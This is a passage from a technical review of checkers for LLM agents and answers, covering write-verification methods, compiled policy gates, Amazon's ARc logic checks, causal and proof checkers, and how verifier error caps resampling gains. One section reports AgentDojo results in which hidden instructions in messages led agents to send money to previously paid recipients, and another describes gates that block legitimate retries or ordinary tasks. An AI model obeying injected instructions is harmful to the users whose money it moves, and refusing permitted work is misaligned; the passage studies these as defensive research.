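In one AppWorld task, the agent has to switch off a user's alarms for work meetings that colleagues have cancelled by email. It searched the mailbox for "cancel meeting", found two messages and switched off two alarms. Under ACCORD, the grounding agent searched for "cancel", found the same two cancellations and approved the work as complete. Under BlackSwan, the model searched again for any cancellations that were worded differently. It found a message titled "Skip this time?" that read "Cannot make it", which meant that a third alarm had to be switched off.

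The table shows the share of AppWorld tasks that each method completed with the model Qwen3.5-27B. ReAct is an ordinary agent without a check. "Thinking" is the model's option to reason at length before it answers. Jiang and colleagues had not released their code, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt ACCORD from its description.

| | Normal tasks, thinking on | Challenge tasks, thinking on | Normal tasks, thinking off | Challenge tasks, thinking off |
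|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 72.4% | 58.4% | 70.0% | 48.0% |
| ACCORD, as published | 81.5% | 69.8% | – | – |
| ACCORD, rebuilt | 79.4% | 63.5% | 76.2% | 55.0% |
| BlackSwan | 88.3% | 84.7% | 84.1% | 81.5% |

The last column exaggerates the difference between the two checks because each agent had one worked example in its prompt. With three examples, the rebuilt ACCORD completed 69.3% of the challenge tasks with thinking off, which cuts BlackSwan's lead from about 26 points to 12.

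In another experiment, Oh and colleagues varied whether the model in BlackSwan looked for faults or for support, and whether it wrote down what it would test before testing. With a written list, the model solved 81.6% of the challenge tasks when looking for faults and 76.0% when looking for support. Without one, the rates were 72.7% and 72.6%, so looking for faults helped only when the model had committed in advance to what it would test. All four versions did far better than ReAct, so much of the benefit probably comes from steps they share, such as reading a tool's documentation before using the tool and matching the words of the task to the functions that an app offers.

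Only the evidence in this check is external to the model. The "Cannot make it" email is in the mailbox regardless of the model's output, and a read-only call returns it unaltered. But the model that proposed the write also chooses which problems to check for, decides where to look and judges the result. If it misinterprets the task, it may never check for the problem that matters.

A checker may also retrieve the decisive fact but misinterpret it. One user asked whether she had returned a crescent wrench in the last two months. The agent searched her returns for "crescent wrench", found nothing and was about to answer no. ACCORD's grounding agent then listed her returns, which included a "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench", but wrongly approved the answer because the name didn't include the word "crescent". BlackSwan's model looked up the product and found that the shop classed it as a crescent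 wrench.

For this reason, BlackSwan offers neither sound acceptance nor sound rejection. A gate offers both for a given rule if it encodes the rule correctly and reads correct records. BlackSwan also doesn't always enforce its verdicts. If the model has rejected three redrafts of a write, the last draft runs anyway. This keeps the agent from getting stuck but would be a poor choice for payments.

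### False blocks, missed violations and delay

A rule written in code can be wrong most of the times it blocks a call. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 cases, but the baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 because it blocked updates that the reference solution includes. Removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, while removing any other gate raised it. The comparison may slightly overstate the cancellation gate's accuracy, since it counts a block as right whenever the reference solution doesn't include the call, even if the policy would have allowed it.

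Comparing two sets of rules can miss a mistake that both contain. In *NOMOS*, the hand-written airline rules matched the compiled rules on all 228 calls that the compiled rules would have refused. But both sets wrongly forbade basic economy passengers from upgrading their cabin while keeping the same flights, which the policy allows. A language model reviewing a sample of the refusals noticed the problem in one conversation, and the booking records confirmed it. The same model made factual errors elsewhere, judging some 23-hour-old bookings too old for the 24-hour cancellation rule.

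Other blocks come from rules that work as intended. Under the compiled airline rules, a customer's confirmation covers only one attempt. In one conversation, a customer approved a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the agent's second try. The agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person. The developers defend the block, arguing that a retry might differ from what the customer approved. A gate could instead compare the two calls and allow the second if it is identical.

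Checking tool calls reduces an agent's success on ordinary tasks most when its proper work resembles an attack. AgentDojo is a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the messages and files an agent reads. For its workplace chat tasks, the compiled rules let the agent write only to people, channels and addresses that the user had named. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 70.5% to zero. But with no attack under way, the agent's success rate fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because many of the tasks require it to act on something it has read, such as a link in a colleague's message. In the banking tasks, where users mostly name the payee or have paid the same one before, the success rate fell by about eight points, which was within noise.

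BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the writes it examined, and ACCORD rejected 8.4%. Those figures don't show how many rejections were mistaken, since a redraft can improve a write that was already acceptable. A better comparison is how often each rejected the agent's final action, which declares the task complete. BlackSwan rejected it in 20.7% of the runs that eventually failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded. ACCORD rejected it in 1.8% of failed runs and 4.1% of successful ones, so its rejections at this point didn't indicate failure.

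A compiled gate can't enforce a clause that the compiler never turned into a rule. In the retail tasks, the gate let through 40 forbidden writes, and 21 of them broke one of two such clauses, one about where a refund may go and the other about exchanging an item for itself. A tool call can also follow the rules and still do harm. In the banking tasks, the gate stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs, a hidden instruction led the agent to send money to someone the user had paid before, which the policy permits.

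Any check on writes has trouble catching a required write that the agent never proposes. BlackSwan partly compensates by having the model look for unfinished parts of the task before the agent may declare it complete. It still left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 challenge tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD.

The gate in *NOMOS* decides in microseconds, so it hardly slows the agent. Airline conversations averaged 21.3 seconds with the gate and 20.1 without it. The developers also built a checker that had a language model read the whole dialogue before each write. With this checker, conversations averaged 37.1 seconds, and task success did not differ significantly from the gate's. When the checker used a smaller model, the agent solved 16% of tasks in all five attempts, half the share it solved with the gate.

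Oh and colleagues counted the tokens each method used, which are the units of text that a model reads and writes. At the same token prices, a challenge task with thinking on cost about 5 cents with ReAct, 13 cents with ACCORD and 45 cents with BlackSwan. An operator can afford to run a coded gate on every call, but BlackSwan's cost is easier to justify for writes that are hard to undo and that no written rule covers.

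## Turning written rules and questions into checkable constraints

A coded gate applies a rule exactly as someone wrote it, so a mistake in the writing goes straight into the verdict. Any exact checker has this weakness, because it needs the rules, and often the question and answer too, in a form that a program can process. Take the airline's rule that Saver tickets are refundable only within 24 hours of purchase. The verdict can go wrong before any logic runs:

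- *The rule.* A model writes "within 24 hours of departure" instead of "of purchase".
- *The question.* A passenger says she bought the ticket "yesterday", and the translation records 24 hours when 30 have passed.
- *The answer.* The agent says the airline "may" give a refund, and the translation turns this into "will".
- *An omission.* Another page of the policy makes an exception for a death in the family, and nobody encoded it.

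The name checks in NOMOS, which catch rules that could never work, would miss all four.

### From a policy document to a verdict

Bayless and colleagues describe Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), an Amazon service that turns a company's policy into a *policy model* in advance, then translates each incoming question and answer into logic.

1. A program splits the policy into passages. For each passage, a language model lists the variables it needs and writes rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic solvers. If the result is malformed, the model sees the error and tries again.
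2. The program merges the rules. Variables with similar descriptions, such as "ticket age" and "hours since purchase", become one.
3. People can then vet the policy model. They can read the rules in structured English, which comes from fixed templates so that no language model can distort it, and they can run test questions.
4. When an answer arrives, three language models separately translate it into a premise P (the facts of the case) and a conclusion C (the claim).
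5. A solver compares the translations. By default, ARc continues only if all three agree in meaning.
6. The solver tests the claim against the policy model M and returns a verdict.

There are seven verdicts, shown here with invented examples:

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text exceeds a size limit | A 40-page complaint |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | "Yesterday" becomes 24 hours in one and 30 in another |
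| No translation | M has no variables for the claim | "The lounge has showers" |
| Impossible | M rules out P | "Since Saver tickets are refundable after three days, …" |
| Invalid | M and P imply that C is false | "Your Saver ticket is three days old, so you'll get a refund" |
| Valid | M and P imply C | "Your Saver ticket is three days old, so you can't get a refund" |
| Satisfiable | M and P settle nothing about C | "You have a Saver ticket, so you'll get a refund" |

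The solver looks for impossible premises first because a contradiction implies everything, so any claim based on one would otherwise count as Valid.

Bayless and colleagues illustrate the process with a park's admission fees. Admission costs $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the admission with credit, which costs 60 cents per dollar and comes in units of five. If they use credit, their discount can't exceed 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A chatbot answers no when a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit.

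Without credit, she would pay $32.50 plus tax, or $35.75, which is 35 cents too much. With credit, the admission rises to $38.125, but she can cover $15 of it with credit that costs her $9, so she spends $32.125 plus tax, or about $35.34, which she can afford. Two Claude models from 2025 approved the chatbot's answer on the assumption that the smaller discount would cost her more. ARc returned Satisfiable, with one scenario in which she gets in and one in which she doesn't.

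Even this verdict depends on how the question and rules are translated. The visitor asked whether she *can* get in, and there is a way, so "no" is wrong. ARc returned Satisfiable because her question was translated as whether her budget rules out entry regardless of what she does about credit. The tax rule is also ambiguous. If the tax applies to the $38.125 admission and not to the money she spends, the cheapest route with credit costs $35.94, and the chatbot was right. A solver can't determine which reading is intended, so the park would have to specify it.

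### What the 99% measures

Bayless and colleagues tested ARc on 563 question-answer pairs three times each, for 1,689 decisions. The correct verdict was Valid in 1,131 of these. Nobody had vetted the policy models. The table compares ARc with a panel of language model judges and with LINC, an earlier system that translates text into logic.

| | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
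|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three LLM judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

*Soundness* here is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, or 1 − 10/1,689. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. One that approved 179 answers at random would approve about 59 wrong ones and still score 96.5%. *Precision*, the share of approvals that are right, is more useful to someone who has just received an approval. About one in 18 of ARc's approvals was wrong. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that the checker approves, and ARc approved about one in seven.

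The researchers chose soundness as their measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of daily conversations and want to know how often a request leads to a wrong approval. That rate depends on the chatbot as well as the checker, so soundness rises when the chatbot makes fewer mistakes, even if the checker hasn't improved.

ARc approved 10.6% of the answers. Bayless and colleagues don't report how many of the rest it definitely rejected and how many it left undecided, so it decided at least 10.6% of the answers on this benchmark, but the exact share is unknown.

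Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also removed almost half of the right ones. This check is a vote among language models, so it can't catch a misreading that all three share. On this benchmark, the panel of judges unanimously approved more than twice as many correct answers as ARc did, with precision only two points lower. ARc also shows which rules led to a verdict, so a person can check them.

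The paper's 99.4% doesn't support the figure in the product's advertising, which uses a different measure. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Read literally, that describes recall, which was 14.9% in the paper's test. ARc's accuracy in that test, the share of all its decisions that were right, was 42.4%. The announcement doesn't name a test, and "up to" could refer to one favourable case.

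### Missing rules and missing exceptions

In ordinary logic, removing a rule never makes more conclusions provable. If ARc's policy model lacks the airline's clause about credits, ARc can't prove that the passenger will receive a $420 credit, so that claim won't get a Valid verdict. A gate that allows anything its rules don't forbid would let the same credit through. Missing rules therefore make ARc withhold correct approvals and make such a gate miss violations.

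A forgotten exception is more dangerous because it leaves another rule too strong. Bayless and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy, which first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. The first translation made both statements absolute, so they contradicted each other. When an answer correctly told a passenger who had been refused boarding that she was eligible, ARc returned Impossible and listed the two rules, so a person could see the conflict. If the translation had omitted the exception, the rules wouldn't have conflicted, and ARc would have approved the false answer that she wasn't eligible.

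After people spent several hours vetting this policy model, wrong approvals on 62 test cases fell from two to none, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of a possible 44. Only about a third of the tests were held out, so the improvement might be smaller on new questions. Some problems were in the policy itself. For example, it offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't say whether a passenger who waits and flies anyway can still claim.

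ARc's verdicts can also help a chatbot correct itself. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of feedback raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%, mostly by fixing answers that had been Satisfiable. Some of these repairs may not help the user much. For example, "If you bought your ticket within the last 24 hours, you can get a refund" is valid, but it doesn't tell the passenger whether she qualifies. Revision fixed 83.3% of Invalid answers within five rounds but none of the Impossible ones, presumably because rewording an answer can't remove a contradiction from the policy model.

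### One graph for the question, or one for each candidate

Answering a causal question requires a causal graph, and when the question is written in prose, the graph has to be extracted from the text. Vaidya and colleagues compared two ways to do this. In the first, the model extracts one consensus graph and an exact solver computes the answer from it. In the second, each candidate answer includes its own graph, and CALVER's six checks score the answer against that graph.

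They described the same small graphs in three styles, with 240 runs for each. The table covers the 153 runs in which both methods could be executed.

| Style of text | Extract one graph and solve | Check each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| States each arrow | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Describes the mechanisms | 96.7% | 82.4% |
| Tells a story with distracting details | 83.7% | 85.6% |

Vaidya and colleagues conclude that an operator should extract one graph and solve it when the transcription is reliable, and check every candidate when readings of the text diverge. The first half of this rule has good support, with leads of 9 and 14 points. The second half has less, because the difference on the stories is three runs out of 153. However, leaving out 87 runs per style favours extraction in the comparison, and an operator who relied on a single graph would need a fallback for when the solver couldn't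 use it. An operator could extract the graph several times and solve it only if the results match, although the model might misread the text the same way each time.

Checking candidates against the graphs the models recovered from the text worked even though most of those graphs contained errors. Over all 240 runs, the models recovered the exact graph 39% of the time from the plainest text and 6% of the time from the stories, yet CALVER beat a majority vote by 50 to 52 points in every style of text.

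This is possible because many arrows don't affect the answer. Suppose a story about the hospital also mentions that patients in the east wing get better meals and rate the food higher. A candidate that misses the arrow from the wing to the food rating can still get the right effect of +10 points. If it instead misses the arrow from severity to recovery, the wrong answer of −14 points can pass, as it did with the faulty graph earlier.

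In another test, Vaidya and colleagues turned published causal networks into prose. CALVER beat a vote by 24.2 points when the text stated each causal link and by 17.6 points when it presented them as a story. They kept only texts from which they could recover the original graph, so ordinary documents may be harder.

The same approach worked on logic puzzles in which every speaker either always lies or always tells the truth. Each candidate included its own translation of the speakers' statements, and a program checked whether the answer was consistent with that translation. Compared with taking a vote, this check raised accuracy from 50% to 77% on puzzles with three people and from 22% to 38% on puzzles with five. An incorrect translation often has no consistent solution, which may be why the check helps even when the model supplies the constraint.

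### Searching for contradictions between two translations

ARc withholds a verdict when its translations disagree. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, May 2026) instead uses disagreement to find the mistake. The system writes test cases for agents that must follow a procedural manual. It doesn't check an agent's actions during real use, but the method would suit any written rules.

A language model reads part of the manual and invents a scenario, such as an employee requesting a monitor that is in stock. It then formalizes the rules twice, separately. One version is a list of checks on the agent's tool calls, for example that the agent must check the inventory and must not order a new monitor. The other is a *world model*, which states what must be true before each tool runs and what the tool changes. A logic solver called Z3 searches all sequences of up to 16 calls for two kinds of conflict:

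- A sequence passes every check but uses a tool when the world model doesn't allow it. The checks may be too weak or the world model too strict.
- The world model allows a sequence that fails exactly one check. That check may be too strict or the world model too loose.

Suppose the checks require the agent to send a warehouse worker for the monitor but don't mention the inventory, while the world model requires an inventory check first. The solver Z3 returns a sequence with one call, "send worker", which passes the checks but violates the world model. A language model takes this example, classifies either the checks or the world model as faulty, and proposes a repair. Z3 then searches again, for up to five rounds.

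Of 703 generated cases, 285 made it into the final set. For the τ²-bench airline policy, 57 of 80 cases passed, but only 43 of 164 passed for a cabin-safety manual of more than 16,000 words. Unresolved cases are meant to go to human reviewers, but Anand and colleagues left them out of this set.

The search finds nothing if both versions contain the same misreading, which is a real risk because GPT-5.4 wrote both. Anand and colleagues read every case that passed and found no such error. The search also misses conflicts that need more than 16 calls. During repair, if the language model misidentifies the faulty version, it may remove the contradiction by changing a correct rule to match a faulty one. Agreement from the start is therefore better evidence than agreement after repair.

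### Causal claims when nobody has a graph

For many questions about society or medicine, there is no trusted graph and no text to extract one from. A language model can still generate a claim about each pair of variables, such as that schooling lowers birth rates. *Evaluating bivariate causal statements based on mutual compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) tests whether all of these claims could be true together. It offers one score for claims about direction and another for claims about size.

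The score for direction is the smallest number of changes that would make a list of causal claims consistent, so a higher score is worse. For every pair of variables, the list states whether one affects the other and whether a hidden common cause connects them. If the claims all describe one causal graph, they can't form a circle. If schooling affects birth rates and birth rates affect child mortality, schooling must also affect child mortality, assuming that separate effects don't cancel out exactly. A similar rule covers common causes. The version presented at ICML calls this the "incompatibility score".

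In simulations, this score was usually close to the true number of errors. But any list that describes a single graph gets a perfect score of zero, even if the graph is entirely wrong. The score also doesn't show which claim is false. If a list includes the claims that schooling affects birth rates, that birth rates affect child mortality, and that schooling doesn't affect child mortality, changing any one of the three would make the list consistent.

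Claims about the size of effects never strictly contradict one another if they agree on the order of the variables and every effect is linear. Jahn and Janzing prove that each complete list of this kind fits exactly one overall model. They therefore measure how plausible that model is. Their assumption is that a model of all the variables should need less hidden confounding than the pairs do separately, because it includes some of the common causes:

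score = Σ over all pairs (hidden confounding in the pair alone − hidden confounding in the full model)

With every variable scaled to a variance of 1, the first term is (correlation − claimed effect)². Suppose hot weather raises sales of ice cream and of sunscreen by 0.6 each, and nothing else connects the two products. Their sales then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the claimed effect of ice cream on sunscreen is 0, which is correct, a hidden cause must account for the whole 0.36 when the two products are considered alone. The first term is therefore 0.36², or about 0.13. In the full model, the weather explains the correlation and no hidden cause is needed, so the score is about +0.13.

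Suppose the language model claims that ice cream sales raise sunscreen sales by 0.5. Taken alone, this pair requires little hidden confounding, (0.36 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.02. In the full causal model, the claimed effects and the weather together would produce a correlation of 0.68, so a hidden cause would have to lower it by 0.32 to match the observed 0.36. That contributes about 0.10 and makes the score −0.08, which is evidence against the list. A smaller mistake can go undetected, since a claimed effect of 0.1 still gives a positive score. However, a language model that reported every correlation as an effect could never score above zero, because each pair alone would show no hidden confounding.

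Jahn and Janzing asked several language models about national income, women's schooling, birth rates, child mortality and life expectancy. Some models scored worse than random numbers, and one of Google's small Gemma models scored best. The researchers say that a low score is evidence of inconsistency, but a high score doesn't mean that the claims are true. Nobody knows the true effects, so the top score doesn't establish that Gemma's claims were the most accurate.

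### Graded costs in Eidoku

Eidoku, which Miya published in December 2025, gives each reasoning step a numerical penalty, whereas logical checkers return one of a fixed set of verdicts. The penalty rises if the context connects the step's subjects only through a long chain of links or not at all, if the step's wording is far from the context in a numerical representation of meaning, or if a neural network classifies the step as not following. Eidoku rejects a candidate if any step's penalty exceeds a threshold.

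The threshold is typically the 95th percentile of all the candidates' step costs, plus a margin of 5% to 20%. Basing it on the candidates lets the checker be stricter in some contexts than in others, but it can also let wrong steps through. If one step in ten is wrong and all the wrong steps have about the same cost, the 95th percentile is the cost of a wrong step. The margin puts the threshold above that cost, so every wrong step passes. Miya adds a fixed upper limit to guard against this, so in such cases the result depends on whether someone chose a good limit.

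The experiment used 1,000 artificial problems of the form "A is B. B is C." Each came with a true conclusion, "A is C", and a false one, "A is D", where D resembled C. Eidoku accepted all the true conclusions and none of the false ones. A checker based on similarity of meaning accepted all the true conclusions but also 47% of the false ones. A stricter version of that checker accepted 75% of the true conclusions and 20% of the false ones.

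According to the paper's appendix, the tested version accepted a conclusion if and only if a path in the context's graph connected its two terms. The false conclusions were false because no such path existed, so the checker was certain to reject them all if the software worked. Miya acknowledges this and argues that a checker should enforce its constraint as automatically as a compiler enforces the rules of a programming language. This fairly defends checking for a path, but the experiment didn't test the graded costs. A path is also weak evidence outside such a dataset. "Anna knows Ben" and "Ben knows Carl" connect Anna to Carl, but they don't establish that Anna knows Carl.

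Miya also argues that errors in extracting the graph mostly don't compromise safety, because software tends to miss links rather than invent them, and a missing link only makes Eidoku reject more. In a causal graph, however, a missing arrow can let a wrong answer pass, as it did in the hospital example.

### What a proof leaves to human judgment

Proof checkers offer the strongest guarantee of any method in this section. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The checker is small enough for people to examine closely.

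A computer-checked proof can be too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude took 11 days to write a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proof has 13 million lines, but stating the theorem takes only one. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A mathematician can read the formal statement, look up its few definitions and confirm that it matches Fermat's claim.

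Stating what a correct program must do is harder for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that would once have taken experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on many unusual inputs. Such testing can try only some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input up to a stated size.

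EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a guarantee that a program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee covers 239 particular ways of calling a set of libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. It rules out a large class of security holes, but it doesn't show that the libraries produce correct output. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy the guarantee. It also doesn't cover other ways of calling the libraries, or a real processor that behaves differently from the model.

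A more detailed statement narrows this gap but doesn't close it. seL4 is an operating system kernel with some of the most extensive proofs of any software, yet its developers warn that the proofs rest on assumptions and that users may expect behaviour the proved properties don't cover.

When Bayless and colleagues ran ARc on a 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules about 1,968 variables, more than most people could review carefully. But ARc's Valid, Invalid and Impossible verdicts list the rules behind them, so a company that wants to check answers against its own policy can start by reviewing the rules that customers' questions use.

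## How checker errors limit the final answer

About one in 18 of ARc's approvals was wrong. An agent could keep generating answers until ARc approved one, but this would make an approval more likely without making it more trustworthy. The same is true of any checker that sometimes accepts a wrong answer, which limits how much extra sampling can improve the final answer.

### The success formula

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The checker accepts a correct answer with probability t, its *true acceptance rate*, and a wrong answer with probability f, its *false acceptance rate*. The selector picks at random among the accepted candidates. If there are none, it returns nothing, which counts as a failure. For each candidate, let

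- a = tp, the probability that the candidate is correct and the checker accepts it;
- s = a + f(1 − p), the probability that the checker accepts it, right or wrong.

Picking at random among the accepted candidates is equivalent to shuffling the pool and taking the first one the checker accepts. A correct answer in position k wins if the checker accepts it and rejects the k − 1 candidates ahead of it, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding this up over all N positions gives

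P(success) = a + (1 − s)a + … + (1 − s)^(N−1)a = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar (2026) proves this result in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and extends it to pools that combine several models. The first factor, a/s, is the checker's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the probability that the checker accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as the pool grows. The probability of success therefore can't exceed a/s, however large the pool is.

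With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a is 0.27 and s is 0.34:

| Candidates | Pool contains a correct answer | System returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% |
| 8 | 94% | 77% |
| 32 | almost 100% | 79% |

With one candidate, the checker lowers the success rate because it rejects a tenth of the correct answers and there is no other candidate to replace them. With eight candidates, the checker is very useful, but success is already close to its ceiling of about 79%, while candidate coverage keeps rising towards 100% as more candidates are added.

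The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are p/(1 − p) × t/f, which here is 3/7 × 9, or about 3.9 to 1. Halving the false acceptance rate f would raise the ceiling to 89%, while accepting every correct answer (t = 1) would raise it only to 81%. Halving both rates would leave the ceiling unchanged but require about twice as many candidates to approach it. If f is zero, acceptance is sound and the ceiling is 100%, however many correct answers the checker rejects.

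*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of published error rates, reports that one language model used as a verifier on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A reward model called AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. For a generator that is right 30% of the time, these rates imply ceilings on final accuracy of 52% and 93% respectively. The reward model would have a lower success rate with one candidate answer (18% against 25%) but a much higher one with eight. However, its 2.0% rate comes from artificially corrupted answers, and real mistakes may be harder to spot.

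Questions also differ in difficulty, which lowers the ceiling. Suppose p is 0.55 on half of the questions and 0.05 on the other half. The average is still 0.3, but the ceilings are 92% and 32%, which average 62%. Uneven difficulty also lowers coverage. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer 96% of the time. They did so only 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Models also tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second model. For one pair, the second model would have added 5 points if the two had failed independently, but it added only 1.6.

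### Filtering a single attempt

The loss with one candidate also occurs in practice. Iyengar used published attempts by a software agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, and another language model's estimate of the probability that each patch worked. Without a filter, a single patch fixed the bug 32.5% of the time. Submitting only patches with an estimate of at least 50% lowered this to 25.1%. Since success with one candidate is tp, the filter must have rejected about 23% of the correct patches.

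The best setting was no filter when the agent had one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more. Submitting the patch with the highest estimate did better than any fixed threshold, by 4.4 points with 16 attempts.

This comparison counts returning no patch as a failure, just like returning a wrong one. A company that sends rejected patches to an engineer might still prefer the filter, because a larger share of the patches it submits automatically would work.

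### When a wrong answer costs more than none

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) introduced the idea of a ceiling on resampling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write short Python programs for two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the checker and much larger sets of tests to determine whether a program was really correct. In one task, a function had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger set.

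A weaker model can't match a stronger one by sampling more answers if the stronger model's first answer is right more often than the weaker model's answers that the checker accepts. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models couldn't match GPT-4o for this reason, even with unlimited attempts.

They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. A correct program scored 1 point, a wrong one lost C points, and returning nothing scored 0. Returning an accepted answer is worthwhile only if the checker's precision exceeds C/(1 + C). When C is 4, precision must exceed 80%. The checker in the table above falls just short, so returning nothing would be better.

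Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why extra attempts can be harmful even when they cost nothing to run. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, the system returns a correct program 56% of the time and a wrong one 11% of the time. If a correct program earns one point and a wrong one loses two (C = 2), that attempt is worth an average of 0.56 − 2 × 0.11 = 0.34 points.

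If the tests reject the first program, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. A second attempt would add correct programs on 8.5% of all tasks and wrong ones on 6.1%. At C = 2, its value is 0.085 − 2 × 0.061 ≈ −0.04, so the system should stop after one attempt. At C = 10, even the first attempt is worth 0.56 − 10 × 0.11 ≈ −0.54, so the system should make no attempts.

Experiments with real programs gave similar results. At C = 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models tested, though the exact number varied a good deal. Wrong acceptances rose much faster with extra attempts for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't identify why. The models are old, but the argument applies to any generator whose errors sometimes pass the checker.

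Retries can also fail because the model is no better the second time. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged answers that were probably wrong, and the model tried those questions again. Let π be the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, R the share of those that a retry corrects, and D the share of wrongly flagged answers that a retry spoils. Retrying helps if πR > (1 − π)D, or

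π > D/(R + D).

Of the answers the detector flagged, 87.6% were wrong, just above the break-even point of 85.9%, at which retries would fix as many answers as they spoiled. Only about 12% of retries on wrong answers succeeded, and the break-even point implies that retries spoiled roughly 75% of the flagged answers that were correct. Doubling the share of successful retries would have helped about as much as making the detector perfect.

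### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

The false acceptance rate depends on both the checker and the wrong answers it receives. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval with the tests held fixed. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Ranking the models by false acceptance rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The same pattern appeared with ten models on MBPP.

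A likely reason is that a weak model's wrong programs often fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's may fail only on unusual inputs that the tests leave out. The strong model's remaining errors may also cluster on tasks with poor tests.

Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, who also studied how false positives vary with a model's ability but found that weaker models produce more of them. The two results are compatible because the studies divide by different totals. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept (f), while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong (1 − a/s).

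Suppose two hypothetical models each write 1,000 programs, and the tests accept every correct one. The weak model writes 100 correct programs and the strong model writes 900. With a false acceptance rate of 1.5%, about 14 of the weak model's 900 wrong programs pass, making up 12% of its accepted programs. With a rate of 31%, 31 of the strong model's 100 wrong programs pass, but they make up only 3% of its accepted programs. The strong model's errors are about 20 times as likely to pass, yet its accepted programs are more reliable because it makes far fewer errors. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship from Bayes' theorem, showing that at a fixed false acceptance rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises as the generator gets weaker.

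Strong generators' errors are also harder for language model verifiers to detect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers on 12 benchmarks. With stronger generators, the verifiers rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of the correct ones. Filtering can therefore help a weak generator more than a strong one. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of both Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B, the gap between them shrank by 75.7%. This is consistent with the limit on resampling, since the smaller model did not overtake the larger one.

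How closely the checker is related to the generator also matters. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define *verifier gain* as the checker's precision minus the generator's accuracy, or a/s − p. In the opening example, it is 79% − 30% = 49 points. Across 37 models, the gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from another family of models. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The most capable model available could therefore be a poor choice of checker if it also generated the answers.

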